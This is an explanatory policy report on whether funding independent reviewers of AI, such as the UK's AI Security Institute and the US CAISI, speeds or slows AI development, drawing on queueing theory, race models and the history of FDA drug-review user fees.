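# Whether funded independent review of AI systems changes the pace of their development

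## What is independent review of AI, and who pays for it?

Independent review of AI is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by people who do not answer to that company. A reviewer is any outside body, whatever its legal powers, that examines an organisation's work, so drug regulators, patent examiners and bank supervisors are reviewers. An evaluator is a reviewer that tests AI models or inspects AI developers. Most of evaluators' work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable available at the time and come from a small number of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

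Britain set up a state AI evaluator in November 2023. The United States and the European Union have their own, and several non-profits do similar work. Recent proposals would give such bodies far more money, or the power to delay a model. The effect of either on the pace of AI development is unclear. More money might let an evaluator finish sooner, or it might pay for new checks that developers then have to wait for.

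### What an evaluator does

Independent evaluators first need access to the model. Anyone can pay to test a model once it is on sale, but before then the developer must grant access, and how much it grants varies. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) adopt an existing evaluation standard's view that evaluators must at least be able to send the model any query and should ideally be able to see its internal workings. Evaluators also need enough computing power and time to investigate odd results.

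The evaluator then tests the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this publicly and in detail. The UK AI Security Institute published it before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The cheapest tests are automatic. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by human experts. Other tests treat the model as an agent. The evaluator gives it software tools and a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find something hidden in a target computer system. Software can score these tasks as well.

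A model may score low only because the evaluator prompted it badly. So evaluators rewrite their prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, or build software that lets it manage files and search the internet. The institute conceded that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get a model to do as much as a well-motivated user could.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and trying to get around those refusals is a separate job for evaluators. Some of this work is expert "red teaming", in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model. They may follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or give the model an open-ended goal ("make a lot of money") and see how far it gets. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet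 search.

Since nobody can run every test on every model, the AI Security Institute sorted its tests into tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. The standard tier, which includes some manual work, takes one to two weeks, and the deepest tier can take several weeks. The institute presented these tiers as what it was working towards, so the durations are closer to a plan than a record of how long reviews took.

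After testing, the evaluator reports its findings to the developer. If the evaluator has found an attack that works, the developer can repair the safeguard before release. The developer later includes some of the findings in the document it publishes with the model. The evaluator does not certify the model as safe, because the institute thought the science was too immature for anyone to do so.

Testing continues after release, partly to see how a model behaves in use and partly because the product changes. A developer may connect the model to web search, or let customers train it on their own data. Outsiders may also find a new way to draw abilities out of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

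They also want outside auditors to look well beyond the model, checking a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. These audits would include systems that the company uses only internally. They grade such audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the top two are not yet feasible. They add that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

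The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own tests, for instance by rerunning them, test the same claims using methods of their own choosing, or provide expertise and staff when the developer's team is short of either. In this account, outside assessment complements internal work rather than replacing it, and the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes.

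### Who does the work, and on whose money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded public evaluator, at least on the figures that governments have published. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so taxpayers fund it. In its research budget plans, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". Press reports in autumn 2026 were still using the older number. An opinion piece in Mint, for example, put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and said it had received £240 million in 2025, but the £240 million is the total for the four later years.

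That plan is already out of date. On 24 October 2026 the finance ministry announced an additional £120 million for the institute, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists the same sum in its account of the Budget. The Treasury's announcement gives no period for the spending. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have about £100 million a year. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller.

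AISI has no legal powers over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. This weakness became clear in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

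The American counterpart, which is much smaller, was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

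Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put it at about eight times. Both can be right, depending on which budget figures are used. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is nearly six times $15 million, and £60 million is eight times $10 million. Neither ratio includes the new £120 million.

Public comparisons of staffing are vaguer. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI had in July 2026. CAISI has had no permanent director since then, and in November AP reported that people had left, that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials were informally reporting to the White House. Its legal position resembles AISI's, in that no developer or other federal agency is legally required to heed its findings.

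The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, impose fines, and require the maker to restrict or withdraw it. The Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before releasing such a model. Legal authority also does not guarantee the Office a leading role in testing. Adan and colleagues use it as their example of a body that, in the joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes, ran tests others had designed.

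Outside government, non-profits and firms do this work. METR, an American non-profit funded mainly by donations, tests how far AI agents can work on their own. Apollo Research and Transluce do related work. These organizations have no legal powers, so they can learn about a model before its release only if its developer gives them access.

### Gate, capacity, adversary and payer

"Funding independent review" can refer to any of four things.

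A gate is a rule that work may not go ahead until a review is finished or passed. Neither AISI nor CAISI operates one. Governments can still stop a model without a gate, and with little input from their own evaluator. In 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed an OpenAI model, and CAISI played only a peripheral role, according to Transformer.

Reviewer capacity is the number of cases a reviewer can finish in a given time with the staff, money, computing power and access it has. Its caseload is the number of cases that reach it in that time. Money raises capacity only if it buys what is scarce. Staff are one bottleneck, since people who can test frontier models earn more in private companies, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress. Computing power is another. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget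 tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A fixed budget covers fewer models if each one needs a more expensive test. Access can also be scarce, and during AISI's 17 days without new American models, no amount of money would have let it test one before release.

Adversarial review is review by a party whose task is to find fault or argue the opposing side, such as a defence lawyer or a red team with orders to break a safeguard. An outside specialist who fills a gap in the developer's own testing staff is not an adversarial reviewer, though they may come from the same firm as the red team. AISI mixes the roles, since it attacks safeguards and also describes itself as a constructive partner to developers. A reviewer does not need the power to delay a system to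 be adversarial. A red team can search hard for faults without that power, and an official who has it might only check that the forms are complete.

Taxpayers, donors or the company under review may pay for the review. A charge that the company pays to fund its reviewer is called a user fee. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and want someone to find payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Payment can also come in kind, such as computing credits from a technology provider. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for as long as it lasts, but only partly controls such credits, because the provider can withdraw them. They consider an evaluator independent only if it can judge and publish without undue influence, has the means to run and repeat its tests, and can keep operating over time.

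A legal requirement for review and the funding for review need to be considered separately. Suppose a country's law already bars developers from releasing a model until the national evaluator has reported on it. The evaluator has one team, which needs four weeks per model, and two developers finish their models on the same day. One model comes out after four weeks and the other after eight. If the government pays for a second team, both come out after four weeks.

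In the second country, the evaluator is the same size but there is no such law, so both models go on sale that Monday whether or not anyone has tested them. This government also pays for a second team, but it passes the law at the same time, and both models come out four weeks later than they would have. The two governments spent the same amount on a second team, but the models came out earlier in the first country and later in the second. If the second government had paid for the team without passing the law, the release dates would not have changed unless the developers chose to wait.

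### Four measures of pace

"Pace" is just as slippery. It can stand for at least four quantities, and a single delay does not move them all. Take a finished model that a reviewer holds for three weeks, when its developer would otherwise have released it at once:

| Measure of pace | What to count | Likely effect of the three-week hold |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in review | Days from the start of a review to its result | Three weeks more |
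| Number of releases | Models made available to users in a year | None, unless delays accumulate |
| Speed of training and internal research | How quickly the developer trains stronger models and gets through its research | None, unless the hold ties up staff or computing power, or limits the model's use inside the company |
| Speed of adoption by users | How quickly people and firms take the model up | A later start, then possibly faster or slower uptake |

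A later release date is weak evidence of slower development. If a developer completes a new model every four months and releases each one immediately, a compulsory six-week review would delay every release by six weeks. But the developer would already be training the next model during the review, so it would still complete three models a year and, after the first delay, still release three a year. The delay would stay at six weeks, and the company's researchers might already be using each new model while it is under review.

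The result in this example would be different if the developer needed income from one model to pay for the next, or if each review took longer than the last. A developer could also release a model on time but delay the next one, if it pulled its best engineers off research to help an evaluator meet the planned launch date.

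## How could funding a reviewer change the pace?

More money lets a reviewer finish reviews sooner, which helps any developer that has to wait for the result. It also changes what people do before and after the review. Developers may submit more models once the wait is shorter. The reviewer may test more thoroughly and find more faults, which take time to fix. A developer that expects a thorough review may spend longer preparing for it, and customers may adopt a model faster once outsiders have tested it. Some of these effects offset each other, and they apply to different measures of pace.

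### The queue

Suppose a reviewer operates a gate and takes one model at a time, in order of arrival. Models arrive at random, and the length of each review is random too, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, then gives the average time in review, counting both the wait and the examination:

average time in review = 1 ÷ (reviewer capacity − caseload)

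If the reviewer can finish 12 cases a year and receives 10, a model takes half a year on average to get through review. The examination takes one month of that, and the other five are spent waiting. Models wait even though capacity exceeds caseload, because they sometimes arrive in bunches and the reviewer cannot carry over unused time from earlier weeks.

| Capacity (cases a year) | Caseload (cases a year) | Average time in review | Cases finished a year |
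|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 6 months | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 2.4 months | 10 |
| 15 | 13 | 6 months | 13 |

A 25% rise in capacity cuts the average time by 60% here because the reviewer was already working near capacity. If it had started with capacity for 24 cases a year and received the same 10, a 25% rise would have cut the average time by about eight days. A reviewer that can finish 12 cases a year but receives 14 falls two more cases behind every year, so the first additional funding only stops the backlog from growing.

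The reviewer finishes ten cases in the second row, the same as in the first, because only ten arrive. Each model comes out 3.6 months earlier, but the number of releases a year stays the same. The third row shows what happens if the shorter wait attracts more submissions. A developer might not submit a model that rivals will have overtaken in six months, but would submit it if the review took ten weeks. Once the caseload reaches 13, 30% more models get through, but the wait is back to six months, so waiting times alone would not show the effect of the funding.

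Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly. The formula assumes that models arrive for review independently of each other, but a handful of companies build frontier models, and they watch each other's launches. If they tend to finish at the same time, the waits will be longer than the formula gives. Other differences from the assumptions make the waits shorter. If every review took exactly a month, the average time in the first row would be 3.5 months instead of six, and an evaluator with several teams can test several models at once. The formula also gives a long-run average, which the queue takes years to reach when the reviewer is near capacity, and models and tests change much faster than that.

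Two further differences matter more. First, most AI evaluators can't hold up a release, so an overloaded one must cut its tests short, and extra money buys more testing in the same few weeks. Second, an evaluator decides how much testing to do. In the example, the money cut the average examination from a month to about 24 days. If the evaluator instead used it to add tests that made each review 25% longer, its capacity would fall back to 12 reviews a year and the time in review would return to six months. AISI warns that cheap tests can understate a model's abilities, which is a reason to spend the money this way.

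### Repairs, caution and trust

Finding a fault delays a release if the developer stops to repair it. Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that AISI and CAISI found in tests before release and that developers then fixed. Whether the repair slows the developer overall depends on how much delay the fault would have caused later.

Suppose a review takes two weeks, one model in five has a serious fault, and fixing the fault before release takes three weeks. Review then delays each model by an average of 2.6 weeks. Without review, the fault is discovered after release and the developer has to withdraw the model for 16 weeks, an average delay of 3.2 weeks per model. Review therefore saves time on average, although it delays every launch. If only one model in ten had such a fault, the average delay would be 2.3 weeks with review and 1.6 weeks without it. The two delays are equal at a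 fault rate of about 15%. A better-funded evaluator that catches more of the faults makes review more likely to save time, but only if those faults would have forced a withdrawal.

Developers may also act before the review starts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company expecting an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier in development. This need not delay the release if the work runs alongside training. But a nervous developer might also hold back a finished model. Suppose it spends three extra weeks on its own tests and then passes the outside review in one week rather than three. The review is two weeks shorter, but the model is released a week later. If review time is counted from when the reviewer receives the case, this would appear as an improvement.

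A funded review could change the pace of development by affecting how quickly customers adopt a model. A bank or hospital may have to test a model before using it, and a credible outside report could replace part of that work. A damaging report would slow adoption. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models users, a regulator, a developer and outside commentators as players in a game. Users can adopt or reject new systems, and commentators can either investigate the developer's claims properly at a high cost or risk giving a wrong recommendation. Funding a reviewer pays for the proper investigation. If adoption speeds up, the developer earns more and can spend the income on training its next model.

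Faster adoption is not always better, though. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models firms in many sectors deciding when to adopt a technology that raises their productivity but carries a risk of misuse. In this model, society learns about the risk over time, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first, to leave time to learn, and faster later. Firms that do not bear all of the harm do not follow this path.

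In the model, faster technical progress can also be a reason for slower adoption. The published version establishes this only for harms that are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity. One rule for all sectors helps but generally cannot produce the best path. An evaluator could supply some of the knowledge that society would otherwise have to wait for, which would justify faster adoption if the news were good and slower adoption if it were bad.

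### The reviewer's own incentives

So far we have assumed that a reviewer uses its money to do more of its job. But reviewers also have interests of their own, and two older theories of government suggest opposite conclusions about the effects of those interests.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues, most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), that the US Food and Drug Administration is cautious because it needs to protect its reputation. If the agency approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, there are identifiable victims, newspaper stories and hearings in Congress. If it delays a drug that works, some patients suffer or die who would have recovered, but few of them can know that the delay harmed them. Approval is also harder to reverse than delay, which the agency can end at any time. So it keeps collecting evidence until another week of it no longer seems worth the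 wait. Patients' groups and journalists can shorten the delay by publicizing the harm it does to patients.

Funding has no fixed effect on pace in this account. The agency could use more staff to reach the same certainty sooner or to demand more certainty. Carpenter's argument also applies only partly to AI. A delayed frontier model is highly visible because a large company is waiting to sell it and can publicize the delay. An evaluator that can't block releases also never has to approve them, so it can protect its reputation by declining to call a model safe, as AISI does, without delaying the release. The pressure Carpenter describes would be much stronger if a government gave its evaluator the power to block a model's release.

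In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of a public bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, staff and prestige come with it. In his model, the legislature that funds the bureau knows what the bureau's work is worth but not what it costs, and the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose the first review of the year is worth £10 million to the legislature, each further one is worth £1 million less, and every review costs £6 million. The fifth review is worth what it costs, so an informed legislature would stop there. The bureau instead offers nine reviews for £54 million. Nine reviews are worth £54 million in total, so the legislature accepts and gains nothing.

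Niskanen's bureau therefore does too much reviewing, but it doesn't necessarily review slowly. The bureau will want to review as many models as it can if the legislature counts models reviewed, but each review will tend to grow if the legislature counts tests or pages of findings.

Economists and political scientists have disputed most of these assumptions. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that officials want money they can spend freely rather than a large total budget, so a bureau might do a normal amount of work at an inflated cost. Niskanen later accepted much of this. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected that legislatures can demand cost figures and refuse a bureau's offer. Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials prefer interesting work in small, prestigious units to running large ones. His account may fit AI evaluators best, because they recruit researchers, who may prefer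 inventing a new test to running an old one quickly. The American centre's flat appropriation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a bureau dictates its own budget.

A private evaluator faces different pressure, especially if developers choose it. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five private organisations to certify AI systems, and similar proposals exist elsewhere. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes the developer would typically pick and pay its own certifier. A slow or strict certifier may lose the client, so this arrangement encourages quick and possibly careless reviews.

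Even when the government pays, the effect depends on the terms of the funding. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a government that funds private evaluators but cannot tell good ones from bad. Good evaluators invest in testing and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example. Bad evaluators catch none, but they save the cost of good testing, which is set at 1. In the model, companies see how good their evaluator is before they decide whether to develop safely, and the result depends on that assumption.

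Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. Companies with a good evaluator behave safely, so the evaluator catches nobody, earns no bounty and ends up with −1, the cost of its testing. A bad evaluator ends up with 0. Good evaluators therefore give up, and the companies go back to unsafe development. Now suppose the government pays every evaluator 1.2 but takes the money back if it discovers that the evaluator missed an unsafe company. The good evaluator keeps 0.2 after its costs, and the bad one loses its payment and ends up with 0. Any payment above 1 makes good testing worthwhile.

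The bounty fails because companies adapt their safety to what the evaluator does. If they were unsafe whatever the evaluator did, a bounty of more than about 1.7 would cover the cost of good testing. The better scheme works only if the government can discover what the evaluator missed, and a government that could do this reliably would already have much of the expertise it was trying to buy.

In this model, effective funding slows development. Bova and colleagues built on the race modelled in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe development is slower and more expensive, and a disaster hurts only the company that skipped precautions. In their main example, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, so a project that takes 8 months without them would take 12 months with them. An unsafe company that gets caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

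At this speed advantage, the payoffs in the model imply that companies as a group gain from slowing down to develop safely only if the risk of disaster is above about one in three. Below that, a good evaluator just delays them, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. If the risk is above about 78%, companies would choose safety without any evaluator. Paying evaluators very generously makes overregulation more likely, because it keeps good evaluators in business where the risks are low. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), adds a test with fewer AI companies. Cutting the number from the main model's 50 to around ten, which is still more than there are at the frontier, weakened the benefit of paying evaluators.

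### Developers in a race

Developers also respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Teams also dislike losing, to a degree called "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

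If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the same level of safety:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a limit of 1

With a maximum capability of 1, full enmity and two teams, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, and so does doubling the maximum capability, because cutting corners then gains a team relatively little. The model doesn't include a reviewer, but it shows why a safety requirement for every team differs from pressure on one team. If a rule raised all teams to the same level of safety, every score would fall equally and the most capable team would still win, whereas a team that became safer alone could lose.

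In the same example, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how capable both are, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. An evaluator that publishes how capable each developer's models are could have this effect.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a full stop to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

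To illustrate their condition for restraint to benefit firms, suppose two firms racing at full speed would both see profits grow by 10% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety knowledge would reduce each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Slowing together is better for both firms only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to at least 5% a year. Even if the risk is higher, each might still race if it expected the other to.

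Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide a new capability until it releases the product, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. An evaluator that tests and reports on internal AI models would shorten the time a capability stays hidden, and so might help firms to slow down. The two models disagree because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety only once, so news of a close rival can only make them reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and either can speed up again if the other cheats. Real developers can also respond to each other, which favours the newer model on this point. But even in that model, transparency achieves little if the firms believe the risk is low.

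*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) deals directly with audits. In its model, three developers divide their computing power between research that makes models more capable, safety research and customers. Being first improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers get through this period in 18 months. It would take 69 months if a common rule set all three developers' research shares for their joint benefit.

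Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. Suppose the audits led every developer to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. In the model, each would then raise its capability research from 50% to 75%, because more safety work makes hurrying less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but by Gan's formula for arrival dates the developers would finish in about 16 months instead of 18. Making safety research 25% more productive has a similar effect, raising capability research to 61%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms that keep pace with safety knowledge move faster when it advances faster.

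These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that developers would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore assumes a race and shows what might follow from it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition produces that much research. The model also leaves income from customers out of the developers' payoffs, so they can spend 75% on research and 25% on safety, leaving nothing for customers. A company that needed the income could not do this.

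Gan's audits affect only the amount or productivity of safety work, and no auditor can delay a model. A gate that slowed every developer equally would be closer to the common rule. The one other way Gan found to slow the race is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead.

If just one of Gan's three developers cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. A developer delayed by a reviewer may also behave worse afterwards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race game against an opponent, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A company might act differently because it has lawyers, customers and a reputation to consider. Still, a reviewer that delays one developer but not its rivals could give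 that developer a reason to take less care over safety with its next model.

### Predictions

Each route implies something that researchers can check wherever a reviewer's funding or powers have changed.

| Route | Prediction | Measure of pace affected | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter queue | With a gate, waits fall, most of all where the reviewer was nearly full | Time in review falls | An overloaded reviewer gains staff, its caseload and tests stay the same, and waits do not fall |
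| More submissions | Quicker review attracts more cases, which use up part of the time saved | Number of releases rises | Waits fall and the caseload does not change |
| Deeper testing | A reviewer that fears visible mistakes spends new money on more tests per case | Time in review stays the same or rises | Extra money shortens reviews and the number of tests per case does not rise |
| Faults found and repaired | Releases come later, with fewer withdrawals and emergency repairs afterwards | Time in review rises, with less disruption after release | Reviewers find more faults but withdrawals do not become rarer |
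| Caution before review | Developers prepare for longer and may drop doubtful projects | Number of releases falls, while time in review may fall too | Organisations that expect a review prepare no longer than others |
| Trust after review | Customers take up well-reviewed products sooner and badly reviewed ones later | Speed of adoption by users changes in either direction | Customers ignore the reviewer's findings |
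| Racing under audit | Audits without a limit on speed leave the race as fast as before, or make it faster | Speed of training and internal research stays the same or rises | Developers slow their training after audits begin, without any limit or gate |
| Shared information about capabilities | Developers that can see each other's internal progress find it easier to slow down together | Speed of training and internal research falls | Developers speed up after an evaluator reveals that a rival is close |

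## Do more reviewers shorten the wait for approval?

If the queue model is right, an overloaded review body that hires more staff should finish its cases sooner. The long record of American drug regulation provides a way to check this. Companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and in 1992 Congress set out to fund more reviewers at the agency.

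### The fee and the clock

*How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson 2002) reports that the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug between 1980 and 1992. AIDS activists were among the critics, since drugs for a fatal disease were delayed along with the rest. The agency had a 180-day target from 1962 onward, but it seldom if ever met it, and the law set no penalty for missing it. A primer by the American Action Forum, a think tank, attributes the delays to a mismatch between workload and funding, because applications had become more numerous and complex while the FDA's hiring depended on what Congress voted each year.

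The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required drug companies to pay fees. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in the first year and $573,500 by 2004, according to *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004). Drug companies had opposed fees in the past. They dropped their opposition partly because approval even one month sooner would save them more than the fee, according to an account quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

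In return, the FDA promised to review nine in ten applications for the most valuable new drugs, known as priority drugs, within six months. The target for other new drugs, known as standard drugs, was twelve months, which the 1997 renewal of the Act cut to ten. The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, and Congress could not reduce the agency's ordinary budget to compensate. The programme expired every five years, so if the FDA kept missing its targets, Congress could let the fees lapse and the agency would lose the money that paid many of its reviewers.

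Most of the fees went on hiring. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,408 full-time posts in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000, and by 2002 fees covered 47% of the cost of processing drug applications. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* notes that taxpayer funding stayed roughly flat after inflation, so the companies' fees paid for the growth.

Drugs then reached approval much faster. These are the times from application to approval in the data that Berndt and colleagues obtained from the FDA:

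| Period | Mean (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First fee programme, 1992–97 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Second fee programme, 1997–2002 | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Review times continued to fall. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products, gives a median of 26.6 months before the Act and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012.

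The FDA controls only part of this time. To meet its target, it must send the company a complete verdict, which may be a list of deficiencies. In that case, the company has to do more work and resubmit. Under the first fee programme, the agency generally met its twelve-month target for standard drugs, yet only 14% of the standard drugs it eventually approved got approval within twelve months. The slowest tenth of all approvals took at least 42 months.

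### Staff or deadlines?

*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues, 2003) gives the most direct estimate of the effect of staffing. It relates the review times of 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 to the FDA's staffing and to characteristics of the companies that applied. Review took 3.3 months less for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff also seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or from fees.

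At 3.3 months per hundred posts, the 372 posts that the drug centre added between 1992 and 2000 would have shortened reviews by about twelve months, which is most of the fall in those years. But the rate cannot hold indefinitely. The centre grew by 1,354 posts between 1981 and 2005, which at the same rate would have cut almost 45 months, more than the average review took to begin with. Diminishing returns fit the queue model, in which extra capacity saves the most time when the reviewer is working near capacity.

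The 843 applications also provide less information than a sample of that size usually would. Staffing at any one time is much the same for every drug under review, so the comparison is mainly between about two dozen years at a single agency. In the most important years, those after 1992, the agency got new staff and new deadlines at the same time.

Olson attributes much of the reduction in review times to the deadlines and the threat behind them. She modelled the average review time in each year from 1971 to 1998 using the FDA's budget or staff, the number of applications it received, and a variable for the years after the Act. Reviews in those later years were 34–35% shorter than resources and workload could explain. She also found that Congress had raised the FDA's budget several times before 1992 with little effect on review times, and that reviews tended to be longer in years when the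 drug centre had more staff. More staff went with faster reviews only after the Act.

That earlier pattern is weaker evidence against hiring than it looks. Congress may have paid for more staff because the backlog was growing, or because applications were getting longer. Either way, staff and delay would rise together even if every new reviewer saved time. The same pattern would appear if a cautious agency used its new staff to examine each drug more closely, as Carpenter's own theory of the FDA would predict.

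The two estimates can't both be right if each describes a separate effect. Average review time fell by about 15 months after the Act, from 30 months to about 15. If hiring saved twelve months and the rest of the reform saved 35% of the original 30, the combined saving would be more than 22 months. Each estimate must therefore include part of the other's effect. The argument continued into 2004, when Olson published *Explaining Reductions in FDA Drug Reviews: PDUFA Matters* and Carpenter published *Staff Resources Speed FDA Drug Review*.

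Berndt and colleagues instead estimated how far approval times would have fallen if Congress had never passed the Act. They used 662 drugs that companies submitted for approval between late 1979 and 2002, and adjusted for differences such as drug type and whether the drug had priority. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the Act. The decline was 7.6 percentage points a year faster under the first fee programme and 3.6 points faster under the second.

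They calculate that the average wait would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002 if the old trend had simply continued. It fell to 14.2, so the Act accounts for about six months of the ten-month drop. Almost all of that gain came by 1997. They think progress slowed after that because the FDA had made the easiest improvements first.

This comparison is better than a simple before and after, but it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the Act. When Berndt and colleagues also allowed for periods when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner, the earlier downward trend disappeared and the estimated effect of the Act grew, although they regarded these results as fragile. The data also contain only drugs approved by the spring of 2004, so some of the slowest applications from the last few years studied are missing, which makes approval under the second fee programme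 look faster than it was. The calculation includes no measure of staffing, so it cannot separate the effect of hiring from that of the deadlines.

The reform probably needed both more staff and a penalty for missing targets. For thirty years the FDA largely ignored a target that carried no penalty, even though its budget rose for much of that time. Reviews became faster when the agency had the people to meet a target and something to lose by missing it. Even after the Act added resources, heavier workloads were associated with longer reviews, according to work by Olson cited in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research.

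Smaller companies may have gained most. In the years just before the Act, large and research-intensive companies with experience of the FDA got faster reviews than others. Olson found that these advantages had disappeared among drugs approved from 1993 to 1995, although foreign companies kept a smaller advantage than before.

Faster review under the Act did not necessarily make drug development much quicker. Clinical trials typically take two to four times as long as the FDA's review, and Berndt and colleagues found that the Act had no appreciable effect on the length of trials. A later programme did better by involving reviewers earlier. Medical Xpress' *FDA's program to speed up drug approval shaved nearly a year off* (2017) describes a study of the "breakthrough therapy" programme, which gives promising drugs intensive attention from FDA staff during trials. Two schemes from 1992, one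 of them a time limit on review, had not shortened the total time from the first human trials to approval. The health economist Adams Dudley concluded that attention from FDA staff made the difference, and that the agency needed enough people to provide it.

How soon patients get a drug also depends on when the company applies. Brown University School of Public Health (2026) describes a study of drugs approved between 2014 and 2018 that compared the United States with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. American patients got new drugs sooner, but the researchers attributed this more to when companies applied and what kinds of drug they submitted than to a faster regulator.

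### Approvals at the last minute

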